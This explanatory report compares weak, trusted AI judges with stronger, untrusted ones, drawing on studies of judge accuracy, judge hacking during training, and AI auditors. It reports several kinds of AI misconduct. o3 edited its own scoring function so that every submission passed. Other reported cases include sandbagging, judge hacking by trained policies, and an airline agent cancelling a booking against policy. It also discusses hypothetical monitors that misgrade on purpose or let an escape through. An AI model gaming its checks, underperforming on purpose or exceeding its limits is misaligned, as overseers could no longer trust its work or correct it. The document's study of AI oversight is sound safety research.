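# The accuracy cost of relying on weaker but trusted AI judges

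## What is a trusted judge, and what is given up by using one?

A large language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text in reply to text. Developers now routinely have one language model, called the *judge*, grade the work of another, called the *policy*, often while the policy is still being trained. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this kind of grading the dominant way of evaluating language models. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the usual reason, which is that human grading is slow and expensive and the amount of grading to do keeps growing.

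A developer who needs a judge can use the most capable model available, or an older or smaller one. The weaker model makes more mistakes, but it is easier to trust because a model too weak to plan a deception can't be carrying one out.

### How a language model grades

A judge is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains a question, an answer and grading instructions, and its reply is the grade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints sample prompts for the common formats. In the simplest, the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10. With a pairwise prompt, it picks the better of two answers. A reference-guided prompt includes a reference answer to compare against, which helps on factual questions that the judge might get wrong unaided. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines a judge as a function that takes an item and a context (instructions, perhaps a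 few examples of past grades) and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a preference.

The prompt can be very short. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics and showed the judge each problem and solution, followed by "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Wang could measure how much more likely "Yes" was than "No" and convert that into a number between 0 and 1. Solutions above a threshold are accepted and the rest are rejected. Other prompts are longer. The one in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 9 and tells the judge to check for answers crafted to get a high score.

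Developers use judges in three main ways. The most visible is measurement, where the share of answers a judge passes becomes a model's reported score. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) sketches a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming when someone is checking. The test gives a model the same tasks with and without a "safety eval" label, and Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If replies to the labelled tasks score more than 1.5 points lower on average, the test counts that as sandbagging.

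Judges also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a programming puzzle, the score can come from *ground truth*, a grade known to be correct from a test, an answer key or careful human checking. No such test exists for creative writing or the design of experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that developers rely heavily on human labels and language model ratings in these areas.

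The remaining use is filtering. A judge can remove noisy or mislabelled examples from training data before another model learns from them. It can also screen a policy's outputs, checking each answer before a user sees it or each command before a computer runs it.

### What "trusted" means

Suppose a company lets a new model do research on its computers and has a weaker model check every action before it runs. The essay *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* describes ways this check could fail. In most of them, the checker can't catch the attack because the new model's trick is too subtle, a clever argument persuades it, or its training never covered that kind of attack. In one, the checker recognizes that the new model is trying to escape but keeps quiet because it prefers that outcome.

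The same distinction applies to grading. An *honest error* is a wrong grade that comes from lack of ability or from bias. In an example from Wang, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the policy had to find the total. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough guide to its ability), gave the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. UK AISI lists biases towards models from the judge's own family, long answers and certain styles.

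*Deliberate misgrading* means giving a wrong grade to bring about a certain outcome. For example, a judge might pass flawed code because the flaw would later be useful to it.

A *trusted judge* is one that its users have good reason to believe will not misgrade on purpose. If they lack that reason, the judge is *untrusted*. These terms describe what users know about a judge, not how well it grades, so a trusted judge may still be wrong half the time. A good many untrusted judges are probably well-meaning. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris set out this vocabulary in his essay *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that deceptive alignment (a model behaving well under testing in order to act otherwise later) would become a notable problem before AI made human workers obsolete, but he considered it likely enough to plan for.

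Developers can trust a model on several grounds. Shlegeris relied on limited ability, testing whether a model can reason through a deception at all and trusting the models that fail. Developers may also trust a model because they know how it was trained and have reason to think that such training does not produce hidden aims. Other grounds are inspection of the model's inner workings or its behaviour under stress, and a long period of use with no sign of bad faith.

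The trusted judge is usually the weaker one because its limited ability is the reason for trusting it. If a model earns trust by failing tests of its ability to scheme, developers will trust models less as they become more capable, and will end up relying on weaker models and treating the stronger ones with caution. A different basis for trust could in principle break this link, and Shlegeris says such progress would make his distinction between trusted and untrusted models obsolete.

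A single wrong verdict rarely shows whether the judge made an honest mistake or erred deliberately. *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* describes a hypothetical checker that lets an escape through after reading a persuasive argument. The argument may have fooled it. Or the checker may have seen similar arguments in testing, noticed that humans had written them, and reported them, then acted differently when the argument was real. The verdict is the same in both cases, but they differ in how the judge will behave next time and how far its test results can be trusted.

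### One hundred solutions, two judges

Suppose a weak judge and a strong judge each grade the same 100 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them right and half wrong, an even split chosen for simplicity. The error rates below come from Wang, who used two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family as judges, a weak one with 1.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 7 billion. Both graded the same answers, which a very small model had written. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the right answers, so their error rates can differ only on the wrong answers.

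| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 40 | 40 |
| Right solutions rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 22 | 8 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 28 | 42 |
| False acceptance rate | 44% | 16% |
| Raw accuracy | 68% | 82% |
| AUC | 0.740 | 0.885 |
| MCC | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Nobody suspects either model of misgrading on purpose, so comparing them shows only how a difference in ability affects the grades. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much a current frontier model differs from its trusted alternative.

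The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong solutions that a judge passes, which is 22 of 50 for one judge and 8 of 50 for the other. *Raw accuracy* is the share of all 100 verdicts that are correct.

*AUC*, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen right solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. Because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, it is the fairest single number for comparing two judges whose thresholds haven't been matched. However, it requires the scores behind the verdicts, and many judges return only a yes or a no.

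The *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or *MCC*, uses only a judge's verdicts and measures how closely they correlate with the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right). It is the product of the correct acceptances and correct rejections, minus the product of the two kinds of error, divided by the square root of the product of four totals (accepted, rejected, actually right, actually wrong). For the strong judge that is (40 × 42 − 8 × 10) / √(48 × 52 × 50 × 50), or 0.64.

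These error rates depend on the answers being graded as well as on the judge. When the same two judges graded a policy three times as large, again accepting 80% of right answers, Wang found that their false acceptance rates rose to about 56% for the weak judge and 22% for the strong one.

### How raw accuracy hides the error that matters

If the mix changes to 90 right solutions and 10 wrong ones and the judges stay the same, the weak judge's accuracy rises to about 78% and the strong judge's falls to about 80%. The gap shrinks from 14 points to under three, yet the weak judge still accepts wrong solutions at nearly three times the strong judge's rate. A judge that accepts everything without reading it would score 90%, higher than either. MCC works better here, at about 0.25 for the weak judge, 0.44 for the strong judge and, by convention, 0 for the one that accepts everything.

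Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with those rates would be about 91% accurate while missing three quarters of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy on the same mix would be about 82%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected the judge that was best at catching invalid feedback.

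*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends scoring a judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right items it passes and the share of wrong items it catches. This score does not change with the proportion of right and wrong items. In one of the paper's cases, with 83 safety violations among 1,000 responses, the judge with the higher raw accuracy missed 36 violations, while the judge with the higher balanced accuracy missed 20. Elasky and colleagues guard against the same problem with *macro-F1*, which averages a judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers.

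The harm done by a false acceptance depends on how the judge is used. In measurement, statistics can undo much of it. The weak judge in the table passes 62 solutions out of 100 when the true figure is 50. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies an old correction from medical testing, which subtracts the false acceptance rate from the reported pass rate and divides the result by the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions. Here that gives (0.62 − 0.44) / (0.80 − 0.44) = 0.50. The correction requires a sample that humans have also graded, and in one of the paper's examples about 200 items were enough to narrow the result to a range of ten points. A weak judge still shrinks real differences, so the developer needs more data to detect them. By the formula that Collot and colleagues derive, a true improvement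 of 10 points would show up as 3.6 points under the weak judge and 6.4 under the strong one.

No such correction exists when the judge is used for reward or filtering. The correction recovers an average, but it can't identify which 22 of the weak judge's 62 accepted solutions are wrong. In training, all 22 are rewarded. Elasky and colleagues explain that a false acceptance reinforces flawed reasoning in the policy, whereas a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. Filtering has the same problem, since over a third of the solutions the weak judge accepts are wrong, compared with a sixth for the strong judge.

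### The choice

The weak judge makes more errors, and although they are not deliberate, they are not random either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that copies of the same small Qwen3 model, voting as a jury, made almost the same mistakes, with error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Asking the weak judge again therefore helps very little. A policy can also learn to exploit a consistent blind spot during training, which is called *judge hacking*.

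The strong judge makes fewer errors, but it still makes some. In the same study, the smallest judge reversed its preference 32% of the time when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12 to 15% for the stronger judges. Some of the strong judge's remaining errors may be deliberate, and if so, the error rate is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a strong judge grades 10,000 solutions, 5,000 of them wrong, and deliberately passes one of the wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points. But the judge can choose the error that does the most damage, whereas honest errors fall wherever it happens to be weak, mostly on answers of little importance.

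To decide between the two judges, a developer would need to know:

- the difference in false acceptance rate on the actual task, with both judges accepting the same share of right answers, and after the weak judge has had whatever help is available;
- whether that difference holds once a policy trains against the judge, and as policies become more able;
- the harm that an ordinary false acceptance does in the use at hand;
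- the probability that the strong judge misgrades on purpose, how often it would do so, and how much more harm an aimed error does than an honest one;
- what the less accurate judge costs in performance, money or time, often called the *alignment tax*, and whether competitors are paying it too.

With an answer key, a developer can measure the difference in false acceptance directly. The probability of deliberate misgrading is much harder to estimate, because a judge that misgrades selectively can avoid detection by grading the answer-key questions correctly.

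## How much less accurate are weaker judges at grading finished work?

Weaker judges are slightly less accurate than stronger ones when they are given the correct answer or only have to spot something obvious, such as a reply that gives instructions for a crime. They are much less accurate when they have to find the flaw in work that looks right. Several studies from 2026 measure this gap on finished work from models that were not trained to score well with the judge.

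### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison, in which 21 models from nine providers made about 541,000 judgments. The models ranged from Qwen 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, to the frontier models of April 2026. On each of three benchmarks, the models picked the better of two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons, labelled with the answer that human experts preferred. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, but each is labelled with the objectively correct answer.

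The table shows how often six of the judges matched the label. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 93.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 90.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 82.9% | 64.5% |

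Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, scores within two points of the much larger Claude Opus on MT-Bench and RewardBench. On JudgeBench the gap is 12.5 points, and Haiku makes nearly four times as many errors as Opus. Qwen 3 8B scores four points below Opus on MT-Bench and 31 points below it on JudgeBench. A developer who compared judges only on MT-Bench would therefore conclude that a weak judge is almost as accurate as a strong one.

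MT-Bench probably obscures the gap between weaker and stronger judges because its labels are subjective. No judge agreed with the experts much more than 85% of the time, which leaves the stronger judges little room to score higher.

Norman and colleagues also computed *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for luck. It is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. The average difference was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Luck can't explain all of the MT-Bench difference, since 85% agreement on an even two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.70, while the judges with about 85% raw agreement had kappas near 0.5. The rest probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, and kappa seems to include them, which would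 lower the kappa of a judge that picks a winner in those pairs.

The rankings did not carry over between benchmarks either. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Some of this difference is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were only 0.6 points of kappa apart on average. Still, a good rank on one benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will do well on another task.

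A weaker judge can be an older model or a smaller one, and a recent small model often loses less accuracy than an older large one. GPT-4o, a large model from May 2024, scored 66.7% on JudgeBench, well behind the small Haiku 4.5 from October 2025. But GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, did hardly better than GPT-4o. However, only an older model can have a long record of use without signs of bad faith.

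### Checking and solving

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In much of mathematics and programming, solutions are likewise easier to check than to find. This is the main reason to hope that a weak judge can grade a stronger policy, since the judge only has to follow the policy's solution.

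Yet weak judges fell furthest behind on JudgeBench, which includes a lot of mathematics and code. Multiplication settles the question about 8,051, but a written solution rarely comes with a single test like that, so the judge has to go through the steps and notice the bad one. Style gives it little help, since both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*.

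A judge checking a solution step by step can reject it after finding one bad step, but has to check every step to accept it properly. A judge that overlooks errors will therefore tend to accept too many solutions. Wang's seven-billion-parameter judge made this kind of error when it accepted a wrong sum of three correct numbers.

When an answer comes without its working, checking it is no easier than solving the problem, because the judge has to solve the problem itself. Checking is also hard when the flaw is an omission, when the judge can't see the facts it needs to grade the work, or when the work is very long.

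### Where a weaker judge loses little

Grading is easiest when the judge can compare an answer with a known correct one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges on 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the verified solution. The judges ranged from Haiku 4.5 and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to GPT-5.5. On average, they were right 96.5% of the time, and lowering their reasoning effort made no difference to accuracy.

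The 96.5% is slightly inflated. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. They settled only the other 47 items by hand. The larger limitation is that this kind of grading needs an answer key.

Weaker judges also do well at recognizing plain features of a text. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on 534 short items, typically asking whether a reply encouraged illegal behaviour or contained personal information. Nearly every model with eight billion parameters or fewer failed to meet the paper's standard, but several open models with 32 billion or more, and a few smaller ones, agreed closely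 with a human annotator's labels. This looks like a threshold above which more ability adds little. Small models have improved since, so the threshold has probably moved down.

The form of the question matters too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheap model called Jev Choice with ordinary language model judges in 27 tests. Only eight showed a clear difference. Jev Choice did better in four of those, three of them on yes-or-no questions, and did worse in the other four, all on graded scales. A developer with a weak judge may therefore get better results by breaking a grade into yes-or-no questions.

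A small accuracy gap doesn't always mean that the weak judge is good. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones (models anyone can download) on RewardBench, but their advantage largely disappeared on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answer pairs used to study safety. The gap can close because the task is easy for every judge, which makes the weak one safe to use, or because the labels are so noisy that neither judge is of much use.

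### When the conversation reads well

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents that handle customer requests for a simulated airline and shop in the tau2-bench benchmark. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a booking that airline policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the agent's work.

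Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand, and three OpenAI models of increasing ability then judged them. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the humans about whether the agent had handled the task correctly. It also shows two kinds of error, approving a forbidden database change and failing an entirely correct episode.

| Judge | Agreement on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
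|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1 | 62% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy document | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule, no model | 77% | 0 | 2 |

gpt-4.1-mini did little better than a judge that passed everything, which would score 57%. Replacing it with the larger gpt-4.1 changed almost nothing, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, gained 13 points. Im's error figures imply that gpt-4.1-mini passed roughly nine in ten of the mishandled episodes, while Sol passed about three in ten. But Sol also failed about 23% of the episodes that the agent had handled correctly, compared with about 3% for gpt-4.1-mini. gpt-4.1-mini passed correct and mishandled episodes at such similar rates that even correcting an average of its grades for known error rates would not make that average reliable.

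Giving the judges the policy document did not help the two weaker models. With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures, so the document made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad.

The simple rule in the last row compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one took place. It did about as well as Sol without the policy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Somebody has to record for each type of request whether a change should happen, and the rule can't tell whether the change was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which the humans found something wrong with the agent's decision to change or not change the data. But a rule has no motives, so it can't misgrade on purpose. On this task, a developer would have lost no measurable accuracy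 by using it in place of the strongest judge.

### Long work with one flaw in it

Research agents search the web, take notes and write a report, often over many steps. In *Time to REFLECT*, Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice flaws in such work. They had a model edit one place in an agent's run or report to introduce a particular flaw, such as an invented citation, a search that goes in circles or a tool call that ignores part of the request. Human annotators checked the edits. Each of 14 judges scored the original and the edited version separately, and a judge succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

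The best scores were 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for final reports. These can't be compared with a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure, and a judge using a 1-to-5 scale will often give two nearly identical runs the same score. But a tie is still a failure for a developer who wants a training reward, because it doesn't train the policy to avoid the flaw.

The smallest judges were close to useless. Qwen3-8B scored 0.7% on reasoning, 3.8% on tool use and 14.5% on reports. Among larger models, the weaker one in a family sometimes lost little:

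| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 43.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |

Weaker judges are clearly less accurate on tool use in both model families. The gaps are small on reasoning and reports, and GPT-5-mini even beats GPT-5.4 on reports, but the smaller and stronger models are both bad at this.

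Judging one step at a time helped every model tested. With a plain prompt that asked only for an overall score, Qwen3-32B went from 0% to 34.3% on reasoning flaws, and GPT-5.4 went from 22.9% to 56.4%. The weaker model judging step by step therefore did better than the stronger one judging the whole run. But the stronger model gained about as much from judging by steps, so the gap between them stayed at about 22 points. Judging by steps can also miss flaws that show only in the whole run, such as a report that gradually drifts off its topic.

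Weaker models also find far fewer errors in research papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested 80 combinations of models and settings on economics papers with known errors. The first reasoning models, in early 2025, found around 30% of the errors. The best models of February 2026 found five in six, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% that July. A developer still relying on a judge from early 2025 would have missed more than two thirds of the errors. Newer models can also be cheap judges, since the lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year.

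The 99% figure comes from papers with a single known error, and models found a smaller share when a paper had several. It also measures only the share of errors found, so a model that flagged every sentence would score 100%.

### Auditors and their false alarms

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) compares how often AI auditors detect misbehaviour by AI agents at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that the auditor wrongly flags one innocent transcript in 20. The transcripts came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and human reviewers had marked cases of misbehaviour in them. The auditors included GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, both of which METR had tested earlier, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

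At that rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and around 80% of sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking and that detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71 to 81%.

The difference in detection between the two kinds of misbehaviour is consistent with how much evidence each leaves. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and explained in its reasoning what it was doing. Every auditor caught this. Sandbagging leaves less evidence, because deliberately poor work can look like a genuine failure. Most of the sandbagging cases were also staged by telling a model to underperform and then deleting the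 instruction from its reasoning, so detection rates could be quite different for a model that sandbags of its own accord.

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A 5% false-positive rate produces about that ratio when one transcript in 30 contains misbehaviour, so three out of five flags would be wrong even with a nearly perfect detection rate. The share of wrong flags grows as misbehaviour becomes rarer. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the ones they could test aren't good enough when it's important to catch nearly every case.

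These headline rates are for the strongest auditors, so they don't measure what a developer loses by using a weaker one. In the same study, two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have gotten them to comply, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Content filters similarly stopped Biskupski and Kleber from using o1 and o3-mini to judge harmful text.

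Strong auditors also make honest errors of judgment. METR relied on AI models to read about 1,300 very long transcripts from a hack by a swarm of AI agents, and its investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it.

### Judges with similar scores

Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, nearly all the judges were accurate, but the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. In training, a judge that errs mostly by accepting wrong answers would do more harm than an equally accurate one that errs mostly by rejecting right ones.

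A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated a question, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, regardless of which answer was there. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) had models judge which of two medical exam questions was harder, and Gemma 3 was highly consistent but often wrong. MedGemma, a model of the same size with extra medical training, did better throughout, and accuracy didn't rise steadily with size. Training in the relevant field can make up for some lack of general ability.

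On matters of taste, some of what looks like weakness in a judge is a difference in priorities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and detail. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 86% of the separate qualities, so they were weighing the same observations differently.

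Cao and colleagues then kept the judges unchanged and used labelled examples to learn new weights for the qualities. This raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels from 63.8% to 69.5%, close to the 70.8% of the unadjusted 27-billion-parameter version. The method is less promising for questions of fact, because new weights can't correct a wrong observation. Judges that disagreed overall agreed about 92% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66% of the time on which had the correct final answer.

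Li and colleagues break a judge's accuracy into eight scores, which they call a *conditional accuracy profile*. Four cover kinds of error in an answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim and a missing qualification. Three cover whether the judge stays right when the style, length or order of the answers changes, and one covers the quality of its explanations. On 139 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of seven judges, at 76%, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was the least accurate, at 51%. On invented facts, Sonnet scored 81% and GPT-4o-mini scored 27%. On missing qualifications, Sonnet scored 37% and GPT-4o-mini scored 52%. Only 30 pairs tested missing qualifications, too few to show that weak judges are better at noticing them, but the strong judge had no visible advantage.

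Li and colleagues also compared judges' results on JudgeBench with their results on JudgeBench-Pro, a version whose pairs contain features meant to trigger judges' biases. Averaged over three of the profile scores, Haiku 4.5 was about four points behind Sonnet 4.5 on JudgeBench and about 20 points behind on JudgeBench-Pro. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, the gap grew from about five points to nine. GPT-4o was nine points ahead of GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, but lost that lead on JudgeBench-Pro, where both scored around 20%.

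## What happens when a model is trained against a weaker judge?

The error rates in the previous section were measured on answers from policies that had not been trained against the judge. Training rewards a policy for every answer the judge accepts, so the policy learns to produce more of those answers, including wrong ones that the judge misses. In experiments with small models, weak judges accepted about half of all wrong answers at first and nearly all of them by the end, while the policies' accuracy either failed to improve or fell sharply.

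### How training multiplies a judge's mistakes

Many of these experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight, and the judge scores them. Training then makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely otherwise. The judge does not change during training.

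Take the weak and strong judges from the earlier example of 100 solutions, half of them wrong. Suppose that the solutions are all attempts at one problem, and that each round of training doubles the frequency of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. Three rounds would have this effect:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted, before | 62% | 48% |
| Answers accepted, after | 93% | 88% |
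| False acceptance rate, before | 44% | 16% |
| False acceptance rate, after | 86% | 60% |
| Policy's true accuracy, before | 50% | 50% |
| Policy's true accuracy, after | 62% | 76% |

The false acceptance rate rises because the wrong answers that the judge catches have become rare and the ones it misses have become more common. Neither judge has become worse at grading any particular answer. A developer who saw only the verdicts would think the two policies were almost equally good.

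This calculation favors the weak judge because it assumes that right answers multiply as fast as wrong ones during training. If a policy can't solve a problem, it has no right answers to multiply, but it may still find a wrong one that the judge accepts.

The damage also depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a judge randomly passes 44% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.36 more reward on average than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a perfect judge, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, found that random errors mostly just slow learning. In one study, a model with seven billion parameters scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct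 rewards. But another model, with eight billion parameters, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

Errors with a pattern are much more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce the pattern. In one experiment, a grader wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When including the word worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to do it. Ordinary language model judges have such weak spots too. One judge accepted a stock opening phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

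Repeated reward is enough for the policy to find a weak spot in the judge, even if it can't see the judge's instructions or inner workings (*Before the Model Learns the Bug*, 2026). Training on a fixed set of labels from a weak judge is safer in this respect, because the policy can copy errors in the labels but can't search for new ones.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that a grader's wrong acceptances do more harm than its wrong rejections. For policies with four billion parameters, the harm increased 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error for wrong acceptances as for wrong rejections.

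### Overoptimization of reward models

The experiments on judges build on earlier work with *reward models*, which are trained on human preferences to give an answer a single score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked how far a developer can train a policy against such a score before the answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labelers and called its scores the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and optimized policies against these smaller models.

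The imitation's score kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve with a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward is *d*(α − β log *d*). For best-of-*n*, in which the developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it is *d*(α − β*d*). In both formulas, α describes how much the policy gains early on and β how quickly errors offset that gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β), so halving β with α unchanged doubles both the distance at the peak and the reward there.

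Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a developer with a weaker reward model has to stop training earlier and ends up with a worse policy. The developer must also know when to stop, which is hard without the gold reward.

More human data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the KL divergence a developer can safely use grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. To double that divergence, the developer has to roughly square the number of comparisons.

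### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

Wang studied the same question with language model judges, which need no preference data. The two policies had 0.5 billion (0.5B) and 1.5 billion (1.5B) parameters and initially solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out grade-school problems. The judges, which had no access to the correct answers, came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each training step used eight answers to each of eight problems, and runs lasted 150 to 250 steps.

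| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC at start | False acceptance at start | False acceptance, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
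| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | 55% | 99% | 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 61% |

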